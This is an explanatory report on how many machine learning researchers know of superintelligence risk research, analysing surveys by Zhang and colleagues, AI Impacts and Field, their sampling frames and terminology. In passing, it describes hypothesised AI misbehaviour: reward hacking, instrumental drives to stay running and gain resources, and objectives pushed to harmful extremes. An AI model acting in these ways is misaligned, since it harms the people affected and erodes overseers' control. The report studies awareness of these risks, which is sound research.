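# How many machine learning researchers have heard of research on superintelligence risk

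## The research field, its names, and what it means to have heard of it

Superintelligence risk research is the effort to prevent catastrophe from AI systems more capable than people. The extreme case is a superintelligence, which would be much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. The research took shape after 2000, mostly outside computer science departments, and for years few people building AI systems paid it much attention. This report is about how many machine learning researchers, the scientists who develop the methods behind modern AI, have heard of it.

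No single percentage can show how many machine learning researchers have heard of research on superintelligence risk, because the answer depends on what the field is called and how it is described. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences how familiar they were with AI safety research. Almost none said that they were hearing of it for the first time. In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and noted in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) that most of them had not heard of AI alignment. The results differ because the 2019 survey asked about a broad label, which the questionnaire had just explained, while Gates was referring to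 a narrower one. Both studies are several years old, as are most of the direct measurements, which date from 2016 to 2024 and cannot establish what researchers know in late 2026.

### Where the field and its labels came from

The worry is older than the field, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces it back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In the following decades, scientists such as I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge speculated about machines smarter than people. The first dedicated organisations date from 2000 to 2012, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. They include the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research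 Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, called the goal "friendly AI", meaning AI that helps people and does not harm them even once it can make plans in the real world.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Oxford institute, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Around the same time, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began to argue publicly that the risk was serious. Many machine learning researchers already knew his name because he had co-written a standard AI textbook. He went on to lead a research centre on the problem, which opened at Berkeley in 2016, and to write *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers.

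"Friendly AI" was by then falling out of use. MIRI replaced it with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda in autumn 2014. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong forum discussion, traces the newer word to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in an essay Russell published that November. Recollections differ, though, and Russell has reportedly denied coining it.

"AI safety" spread for another reason. The writer of *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, sees its adoption around 2015 as an attempt to make the fear of human extinction respectable by filing it together with problems like self-driving cars that crash. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five topics for machine learning researchers:

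- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its measured goal without doing the intended task
- supervising systems whose work is costly to check
- exploring safely while learning
- coping with inputs unlike the training data

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats this agenda as the point where Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns became technical work. The agenda also let researchers spend a career on AI safety without thinking about superintelligence.

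AI companies then set up their own teams. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano led a team on aligning language models and helped to develop the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by the same former research director, describes how this work changed the meaning of "alignment". GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could already translate and answer questions, but it did not follow instructions, so users had to write clever prompts to get what they wanted. Alignment techniques turned it into a product. Mainstream researchers began using "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want, and a term that had once referred only to the superintelligence problem came to cover everyday engineering too. Joe Carlsmith still uses the older sense in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, where a solution means avoiding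 loss of control over superintelligent AI while still getting its main benefits. People who wanted an unmistakable name for the narrow concern have tried "existential safety". Others have moved to "AI security", and the UK institute now has "security" in its name.

The field stayed small all this time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the early 2020s, repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. Zhang's team had emailed ten times that many conference authors for a single survey. A machine learning researcher of that period could easily have gone years without meeting anyone who did this work.

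### Five kinds of awareness

"Having heard of it" can mean at least five things:

- Having met the general worry. The researcher has come across the idea that very capable AI might escape human control, perhaps only in a film or a newspaper.
- Recognising a label, such as "AI alignment", as the name of a research topic.
- Knowing the central argument well enough to say why a machine might do great harm that nobody intended.
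- Knowing who works on it: a person, an institute, a team in a company.
- Having read some of the research.

The central argument needs spelling out, because it differs from the version in films. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), from a group that studies the future of AI, put Russell's summary of it to machine learning researchers. Russell sets consciousness aside and starts from a machine that is simply very good at making decisions. People give it a goal, and the goal may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep itself running and to gain computers and other resources, since these help with almost any task. (The field's name for this is "instrumental convergence".)

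Russell then adds that when a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes if doing so improves the objective even slightly, because nothing in the objective keeps them at sensible values. Suppose a controller for a city's traffic lights has the single objective of cutting drivers' average waiting time. The controller also affects how long pedestrians wait, but its objective doesn't include that, so the best solution by its measure may be never to let pedestrians cross. Someone who has heard only that "robots might turn evil" knows of the worry but not this argument for it.

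The evidence suggests that the five don't form a single scale, because people can know some parts of the research without knowing others that seem more basic. Under Gates's transcripts, a commenter wrote that, in their experience, many AI researchers had read at least part of Bostrom's book. Gates replied that few of the interviewees had heard of alignment. The comment is an anecdote, and the reply is an impression from interviews that Gates had not finished analysing, but the two need not conflict. *Superintelligence* came out before "alignment" caught on, so a person could have read several chapters of it and still not recognise the word. People can also know the word without knowing the arguments behind it. In Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts rated their familiarity with separate terms, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". They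 were much more familiar with "the AI alignment problem" than with "instrumental convergence", though the second is a main step in the argument for worrying about the first.

The former UK research director quotes one researcher whose remark shows an odd mix of familiarity and ignorance: "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". This person has plainly heard of the worry, recognises both labels and works under one of them. They would score in the top category on a questionnaire about familiarity with alignment. Yet they seem not to know that "alignment" was the name chosen for the very problem they were dismissing, and the remark gives no sign that they know who first worked on it or why. The director adds that the same researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier.

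A count of researchers who have heard of work on long-term AI risk also has to include those who don't think it valuable, such as Michael Littman, a machine learning professor at Brown University. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) records this view and his expectation that machines as smart as humans would arrive eventually but were very far off.

### Whom the studies ask

Nobody keeps a register of machine learning researchers, so a survey needs another list to draw its invitees from, called a sampling frame. Most of the studies on this question have used the author lists of the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, which are public and include only people who have recently done peer-reviewed research. Zhang and colleagues invited people with papers at the 2018 conferences, plus a group with papers from 2015 who had taken part in an earlier survey. Gates drew most interviewees at random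 from researchers who had submitted papers in 2021. In practice, "machine learning researcher" in this literature means a recent author at one of two selective conferences, and many of those authors are doctoral students.

That leaves out a lot of people. Zhang's team point to industry researchers who work on products and seldom publish at these venues. Engineers who train and deploy models without writing papers are missing too, as are researchers whose subfields have their own conferences. The results are also weak evidence about researchers in China. Only 12% of the 2019 respondents worked anywhere in Asia, though 39% had earned their first degree there, and very few did their research in China.

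Field used a looser sampling frame. It consisted mostly of NeurIPS authors, plus about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of Field's own LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Safety researchers made up 9% of the respondents. By definition they know about safety research, so any average that includes them overstates how much other researchers know about it.

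Most people invited to these surveys don't respond. The response rate was 17% in the 2019 survey (524 of 3,030) and 10% in Field's (111 of 1,090). A low response rate doesn't bias the result if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Let *r* be the response rate, *a* the share of respondents who have heard of the field, and *b* the share of non-respondents who have. The true share is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, but the survey's estimate is *a*, so the error is (1 − *r*)(*a* − *b*). With a response rate of 17% and a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups, the error is about 17 points. This error is called non-response bias, and sending more invitations doesn't reduce it.

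However, *b* is unknown. To check for bias, Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on 446 people who had not replied. Respondents were more often academics (80% against 68%) and more often doctoral students (33% against 20%). Their average h-index was lower, at 14 against 20. (A researcher has an h-index of 14 if 14 of their papers have at least 14 citations each.) The team saw no worrying bias overall. But you can't tell from someone's job and citation count whether they have heard of AI safety, which is what matters here.

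The wording of a survey invitation can affect who responds. An email announcing a survey on AI safety will appeal most to people who already care about the subject. In the invitation, Gates asked how researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field" and didn't mention AI safety, which removes that source of bias. But the response rate was still very low, and Gates thought this skewed the sample towards friendly people. It is unclear whether friendly researchers know more or less about superintelligence risk than unfriendly ones.

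### How the question changes the answer

Surveys usually show people a term and ask whether they know it. This prompted recognition is much easier than naming the term unaided. It also invites some bluffing, because a term like "scalable oversight" sounds like something a well-read researcher ought to have seen. Field put four ordinary machine learning terms beside four from AI safety, which gives a useful baseline, but all eight were real. Including a made-up term would have shown how many respondents claim to know terms that don't exist.

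Definitions probably matter more. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 12 have come across research on superintelligence risk, 45 have worked on or read about making image classifiers cope with blurred or mislabelled pictures, and 8 are in both groups. If a survey asked whether they knew of research on preventing catastrophe from superintelligent AI, 12 would say yes. If it then defined AI safety research as making AI systems more robust and reliable, and asked whether they knew of that, 49 (12 + 45 − 8) would say yes, even though their knowledge hadn't changed.

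The large surveys used broad definitions. In 2019, the text respondents read before the familiarity question covered robustness and interpretability as well as alignment. The 2016 definition listed long-term existential risk as only one of several examples.

A definition this broad takes in much work that has little to do with superintelligence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, found by searching two large databases in November 2023 for work on AI that also mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and then by following citations. It sorted them into eight groups by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", had the leading examples closest to superintelligence research. One was about whether an AI agent would accept correction from people,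 and another was about agents that can rewrite their own code. The review did not cover LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on superintelligence research appears, so it understates how much of that writing exists. It is a better guide to what a conference author would come across in ordinary reading.

Leaving the definition out of the questionnaire would not solve the problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025, *What Is AI Safety?*) find no consensus on what "AI safety" covers. They argue that many AI safety researchers would accept a definition that covers every harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, but often speak and act as if the field were about catastrophes from future systems. Two respondents could both tick "very familiar" while one was thinking of corrupted images and the other of human extinction.

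## Large surveys of how familiar researchers say they are

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 97% of those who answered the question on AI safety research rated their familiarity above zero on a scale from 0 to 4. The figure is probably about right for AI safety as the team broadly defined it, but it is weak evidence of how many had heard of research on superintelligence risk. AI Impacts ran the other large survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. Many of its questions are about machines that outdo people at everything, but none is about whether respondents know of any research on the danger.

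### The 2019 answers

The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019. Zhang's team offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 took part, and 284 of them (about 9% of those contacted) got the questions on AI safety.

Those 284 first read a short introduction. It described AI safety research as work on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operator intends, and it gave three examples:

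- making algorithms interpretable, so that people can see why a system gave the answer it did
- making systems robust to conditions unlike their training, and to adversarial inputs, such as a photograph that someone has subtly altered to fool a classifier
- making sure that a system's behaviour matches what its operator truly intends

Respondents then used a slider to answer the question "How familiar are you with AI safety research?" Zero meant not familiar at all, such as hearing of the concept for the first time, and four meant very familiar, such as having worked on the topic. The positions in between had no description.

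| Position on the slider | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (not familiar at all) | 8 | 3% |
| 1 | 71 | 25% |
| 2 | 90 | 32% |
| 3 | 72 | 25% |
| 4 (very familiar) | 42 | 15% |

One person gave no answer. The mean of the other 283 answers is (71 × 1 + 90 × 2 + 72 × 3 + 42 × 4) / 283 = 635 / 283, or 2.24, a little above the middle of the scale. The sampling error in the mean is about 0.13 either way, so sample size is not the main worry.

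The eight people who answered zero had all published at leading machine learning conferences and had just read that interpretability counts as AI safety research. It is hard to believe that none of them had heard of making an algorithm interpretable. More likely they were reacting to the label "AI safety", which they had not seen used this way. If so, the 3% roughly estimates the share of authors who had never encountered the label.

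### What the respondents were rating

None of the three examples refers to superintelligence, catastrophe or extinction. The one about the operator's true intentions comes closest, but it applies equally well to a warehouse robot that stacks boxes in the wrong place.

The slider could rank researchers in the wrong order by whether they have heard of superintelligence risk research. A researcher who has spent five years on adversarial images and has never heard of Bostrom or MIRI belongs at 4 by the slider's own description. A theorist who has read *Superintelligence* and argued about it with colleagues, but has never worked on robustness or interpretability, might modestly choose 1 or 2.

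A rough calculation suggests that most of the 42 respondents who called themselves very familiar with AI safety research were probably thinking of robustness or interpretability. The slider gave having worked on the topic as an example of being very familiar with it. If the respondents were typical, 15% of the 3,030 people contacted, or about 450, would have chosen that end of the scale. That is 50% more than the estimated 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers in the world. The comparison is loose, because having worked on the topic was only an example, a single paper would count as work, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

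Other parts of the questionnaire don't show whether respondents had heard of research on superintelligence risk. Zhang's team listed 13 problems that AI might cause, gave each respondent five, and asked how important it was to manage each one carefully over the next ten years. Two items are close to superintelligence risk. The researchers gave the first, making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, a mean of 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave it 2.55 in an earlier survey. The second, preventing failures of critical AI systems, got 2.57, but its examples were a power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash. A respondent could rate both as very important without having considered a machine more capable than people.

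Familiarity scores were also only weakly linked to opinions about safety research. Zhang's team asked how much priority such research should get, from −2 (much less than today) to 2 (much more). Each extra point of familiarity went with about 0.1 points more on this scale. The link would probably have been stronger if high familiarity scores had come mainly from people who had read arguments about catastrophe, though some people read those arguments and reject them.

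### A definition that named existential risk

ESPAI mainly asks respondents to forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible and how good or bad it will be for humanity. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later rounds. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 responded. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 responded. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast.

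In ESPAI, AI Impacts defined AI safety research as research whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. A method that helps a classifier label blurred pictures correctly would count only if its inventors were mainly trying to reduce a risk, whereas under the 2019 definition it would count regardless of their aim.

The examples differed too. ESPAI gave four in 2016:

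- making algorithms easier to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks from AI systems
- formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI

The second of these is superintelligence risk research, or close to it. The 2019 introduction has no similar example, because Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the definition after consulting machine learning researchers who worked on AI safety. The 2019 survey was the one that asked about familiarity, but without such an example, its answers don't show how many researchers had heard of research on superintelligence risk.

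ESPAI kept the example but asked a different question about it: how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with today.

| Survey | People given the question | Wanted more priority for safety research | Definition named existential risk | Asked about familiarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI 2016 | 167 | 49% | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 284 | 68% | No | Yes |
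| ESPAI 2022 | 263 | 68% | Yes | No |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | Yes | No |

Zhang's team warned that the rise from 49% to 68% might come from their new definition. The caution was reasonable, since they had also reworded or altered many of the original questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). But that survey returned to the 2016 definition, which included existential risk, and 68% again wanted more priority, so the new definition seems a less likely explanation for the rise.

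A small experiment in 2023 also suggests this. Grace and colleagues showed half of the respondents a fifth example of AI safety research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models, and found no significant difference between the two halves' answers.

So the listed examples seem to have had little effect on what researchers said about priority. Researchers may have been answering whether more effort should go into making AI safe, and a person can want that without knowing who does the work or what it involves. The 70% is therefore poor evidence of awareness, even though the survey's definition named the right kind of research.

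The surveys also raise awareness a little. Everyone who read ESPAI's definition had then heard that research on existential risk from AI exists. Zhang's team drew some of its invitees from the 2016 ESPAI, so some of them had already read a definition of AI safety research, and anyone who remembered it already knew of the concept.

### How much thought researchers had given to it

ESPAI's nearest approach to a question about awareness comes at the end, next to the items on where people work and what they study. It asks how much thought the respondent has "given in the past to social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the five possible answers, each with an example of what a person choosing it might say:

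| Answer | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

In 2023, 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". A companion question asked how much they had thought about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 7.6% chose the highest answer.

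Grace and colleagues don't report the shares for the other four answers, or any shares for 2016 and 2022. An appendix table does give two combined counts for 2023: 621 people had thought about social impacts "very little" or "a little", and 1,113 had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". Taken at face value, these counts would put roughly 42% of the respondents in the upper group.

In that table, 71% of the upper group gave a probability above 10% to an extremely bad outcome, so the group's median must also be above 10%. But the next table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for the same outcome among people who had thought more, so at least one of the tables contains an error. The mistake might be confined to the percentages, or somebody might have swapped the columns, in which case the larger group would be the one that had thought little. The group sizes are therefore too doubtful to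 use.

Even a full and correct distribution of answers would not show how many respondents had heard of the research. Someone who had thought a lot about what very clever machines would do to jobs, schools or democracy would answer "a lot", even if they had never learned that anyone studies how to keep such machines under control. Another person might have heard a conference talk on AI alignment, found it unconvincing and not thought about it since. They might truthfully answer "very little" despite having heard of the field.

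"Social impacts" is also a broad phrase, and researchers who had thought hard about the social impacts of AI could have been thinking about many problems other than loss of control. The 2023 survey also asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the following thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. Grace's team ranked the scenarios by how many people felt extreme concern, and the one closest to superintelligence risk, in which a powerful AI system has the wrong goals and causes a catastrophe, came seventh.

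It seems fair to guess that most people who chose the top answer, "a particular interest" in smarter-than-human machines, had come across some superintelligence risk research by October 2023, when books and newspapers covered it widely. That would make a tenth of the respondents a plausible minimum for how many had heard of the research. The answers of the other nine-tenths don't support a similar guess, since reading "something about it now and again" could mean reading a technical paper or a magazine article about robots.

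### What the extinction estimates show about awareness

ESPAI's best-known results are its estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists three versions of the question:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
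| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The breakdown by amount of thought suggests that researchers can give such numbers without knowing the arguments behind them. People who had given the subject little or very little thought had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample on two of the three versions. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9%.

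The question itself mentions extinction, so respondents could answer with a small round number without knowing anything about safety research. Such answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of the odds of rare events. Grace's team thinks, plausibly, that AI researchers may be less easily swayed, because they know the subject and are used to working with numbers.

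The gap between 5% and 9% may exist because learning more about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people spend more time on it. Grace's team raises the second possibility, and a single survey can't separate the two.

Much the same applies where ESPAI presents an argument and asks respondents to judge it. In 2023, 86% of those who read Russell's summary of the risk said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. AI Impacts did not ask whether they had seen the argument before, though that question would have measured awareness better than anything else in the survey.

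Other surveys of the period have the same limitation. Grace's team cites a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. As with ESPAI, respondents could have agreed without having heard the idea before.

### What they thought the worry was

One part of ESPAI hints at what researchers had in mind when they heard about risks from AI. The 2016 survey asked some respondents how far people's concerns about future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and then asked them to describe the most important misunderstandings in their own words. These questions came before Russell's summary, so the respondents had not yet read the argument as safety researchers make it.

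AI Impacts received 118 responses, and 74 of them described a misunderstanding. One person sorted the descriptions into categories and a second person checked the sorting. Some descriptions went into more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than 74.

| Misunderstanding that respondents attributed to people | Descriptions |
| --- | --- |
| Underestimating how far off human-level AI is at the current pace | 13 |
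| Thinking that AI will control us or come into conflict with us | 11 |
| Overestimating what AI can already do | 10 |
| Underestimating how far AI is from handling general, open-ended tasks | 9 |
| Expecting AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
| Taking too much from fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
| Thinking that AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
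| Relying on poor reporting | 5 |

The most common complaints were that people were afraid because they thought AI was more advanced than it was. A researcher can hold that view and still know the safety literature well, since much of it is about preparing for AI that may be decades away.

The answers about sentience and about AI leaving its programming are more revealing. Russell's argument depends on neither, because the danger it describes comes from a machine pursuing the objective people gave it. A researcher who names sentient or disobedient machines as the great misunderstanding is correcting a fear from films. None of the named categories mentions badly chosen objectives, although some of the dozen descriptions categorized as "other" might have.

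These answers suggest that some machine learning researchers in 2016 knew the worry mainly in its popular form. They don't prove it, because AI Impacts asked about "people's concerns", and a researcher who understood Russell's argument might still have thought that most people got their fears from films. There are also only 74 descriptions, all from before the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 public statements on AI risk.

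Later rounds repeated the multiple-choice part. In 2022, 59% of respondents said that people's concerns were due to misunderstandings "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In 2023, when AI risk was constantly in the news, the figure was only slightly lower, at 55%. Grace and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers think the general public misunderstands AI. The survey did not cover whether respondents thought the same of specialists in AI safety.

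### Who answers, and who doesn't

Most of the people AI Impacts reached did not respond to its survey (83% in 2022 and 85% in 2023). If researchers who already think about the future of AI were more likely to respond, the survey overstates how much thought the profession has given to the subject, and probably how worried it is.

The 2023 emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but they linked to earlier rounds of ESPAI and included some of the organisers' names and affiliations. Grace's team acknowledges that anyone who followed the links, or remembered the press coverage of earlier rounds, could have worked out what sort of survey it was.

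The team first replies that a response rate of 15% is ordinary. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, like theirs, could expect about 10%. ESPAI's response rate was therefore no worse than that of similar surveys, but they may all have the same bias.

The second reply is stronger because AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should attract some who have no interest in the subject. It first offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of about the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

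Grace's team also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Academics and less-cited researchers were therefore over-represented, as they had been in 2019. The team found that most such characteristics had no significant association with people's forecasts. That is reassuring about the forecasts but, like the 2019 check, doesn't show whether uneven response rates biased the results on awareness.

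On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with only 73% in 2022. Only about one in eight of the people contacted in 2022 would have seen a question near the end, which is where the original questionnaire placed the one about past thought.

The reply most relevant to awareness is that only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace's team argues that this share would have been far higher if enthusiasts had been heavily overrepresented in the survey.

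How much this rules out is easy to work out. Let *p* be the share of all invited researchers who would choose the top answer, and suppose that such people are *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their share among respondents is then

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

If enthusiasts were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues (*k* = 2), their 10.3% share of the sample (*s*) would imply a share of about 5.4% in the surveyed population (*p*). If they were three times as likely (*k* = 3), *p* would be about 3.7%.

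The figure does show that enthusiasts were a small minority of respondents, whatever their share of the profession. That is a good defence of ESPAI for its main purpose, because a tenth of the sample can't shift a median very far. It is a weaker defence of ESPAI as a guide to awareness. For awareness, the most important bias is milder, in that people who have merely heard of the subject may be slightly more likely to open the email than people who haven't. This would increase the share of middle answers and leave the share of top answers almost unchanged. To detect it, someone would have to follow up with a small random sample of non-respondents until most had answered a question or two.

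## A survey of which technical terms researchers recognise

Field's 2024 survey is better evidence than the 2019 slider question because respondents rated separate terms, some of which rarely appear outside the literature on superintelligence. About two-thirds knew at least a little about "the AI alignment problem", and 37% about "instrumental convergence". Several websites give the second figure as 21%, repeating a mistake in the paper's abstract.

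### The people and the terms

The paper, published in February 2025, does not give dates for the survey, but other records narrow them down. ERA, a Cambridge fellowship programme in AI safety, lists the project as Field's fellowship work on its page *Our Fellows*, and its call for applications says the 2024 fellowship ran from 1 July to 23 August. Partway through the survey, each respondent read one of four short texts. One was Knight's *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI* (2024), a WIRED article published on 2 August 2024. The manuscript is dated 25 January 2025, so the survey in its published form must have run between August 2024 and January 2025, about two years after the release of ChatGPT.

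Most of the results probably describe fewer people than the 111 who responded. The paper gives the sample as 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. No whole numbers out of 111 produce all four percentages, but 57, 14, 8 and 7 out of 86 do. Field also mentions that 87 people got past the reading into the last third of the survey. The sample therefore probably included eight safety researchers.

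The consent form stated that the survey would assess familiarity with AI safety concepts, which may have discouraged some people who had never heard of any. Non-response can also remove people who know the subject well. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions in an AI Impacts survey and declined to take part, objecting that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

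Respondents rated each of eight terms on five steps: "Never heard of it", "Heard of it", "Know a little", "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well". Field thought that earlier surveys had not measured familiarity with AI safety, overlooking the 2019 self-ratings. Field took four terms from two reviews of the safety literature:

- The AI alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.
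- Scalable oversight means methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people.
- Instrumental convergence is the tendency to seek means such as staying switched on, whatever the goal.
- Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had longer to think.

The other four came from machine learning courses at Stanford: machine learning algorithms, logistic regression, empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields.

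### How well respondents knew them

For the safety terms, Field reports what share of respondents chose one of the lowest two steps and what share chose one of the highest two. The rest must have chosen "Know a little".

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
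| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

With a sample this small, the sampling error on each figure is up to about ten percentage points either way.

The machine learning terms give a baseline for how many researchers will be unfamiliar with any specialist term. Everyone knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression. But 43% had either never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard of it. The same was true of 41% for Markov random fields, which model many variables at once when each depends directly on only a few neighbours, like the pixels of an image. More respondents knew something about the alignment problem than about either of these, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

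The result for empirical risk minimization is odd at first sight. The term means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training examples. In symbols, given *n* examples with inputs *xᵢ* and correct answers *yᵢ*, one looks for the model *f* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *L* measures how wrong each answer is. Nearly everyone who trains a neural network does this or something close to it. So a large minority of respondents barely knew the name of a thing that most of them probably did for a living, and it would be rash to assume that those who didn't know "instrumental convergence" had never met the idea.

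Field also graded the terms by how specialised they were. Empirical risk minimization got the same grade as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence but was better known by 15 to 20 points. Markov random fields got the same grade as coherent extrapolated volition but were better known by 36 points. The grades were Field's own judgement, and it is debatable whether Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool, should share a grade with coherent extrapolated volition, one writer's proposal. Still, the results suggest that these researchers knew safety terms less well than ordinary technical terms that were roughly as specialised.

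Of the eight terms, instrumental convergence is probably the most useful for measuring who has heard of superintelligence risk research, because it is hardly used outside arguments about very capable AI. Recognising "alignment" is weak evidence, since the word also has an everyday engineering sense. The 37% of respondents who knew at least a little about instrumental convergence include the safety researchers. If all eight safety researchers knew something about it, so did about 24 of the other 78 respondents (31%), while the rest had at most heard of the term. Among academics alone, 30% knew something about it. If people rated themselves honestly, roughly three in ten respondents outside safety research had met at least one idea from superintelligence risk research, and others will have met the research without remembering the term.

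### The 21% figure

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. These can't both be right, because if only 21% had heard of the term, the other 79% would have chosen "Never heard of it", and only 63% chose that or the next-lowest answer.

At least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, because that many said they knew at least a little about it. The full share also includes those who chose "Heard of it", but Field's table combines them with people who had never heard of the term, so the exact figure can't be calculated from it. If the remaining 63% split evenly between those two answers, about 68% had heard of it.

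The slip recurs in the paper's discussion, where Field writes that only 8% had heard of coherent extrapolated volition. The correct minimum is 23%.

More than a year later, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) and The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026) still repeated the wrong figure for instrumental convergence as evidence of how little AI experts know. The table can also be misread in the opposite direction. Intelligibberish's *The Dunning-Kruger Apocalypse* reports that 77% of experts "had never encountered" coherent extrapolated volition, but that 77% includes everyone who had heard of it but knew nothing more about it.

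### Knowing the idea without the term

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Since only 37% knew something about instrumental convergence, the thesis that predicts such drives, at least 14% of the sample agreed while knowing at most its name. Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than academics (an average of 3.71 against 3.35 on a five-point scale), although they knew the technical terms far better.

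However, a respondent could agree with the statement without knowing the argument. They might picture a machine simply developing a will to live, rather than one protecting its ability to reach a goal. A careful reader of the safety literature might even disagree with the statement because of the word "spontaneously". The 51% does show that a vocabulary test misses many people who have come across the general worry.

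### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, a survey of opinions would also roughly measure awareness, since most sceptics wouldn't have come across the arguments.

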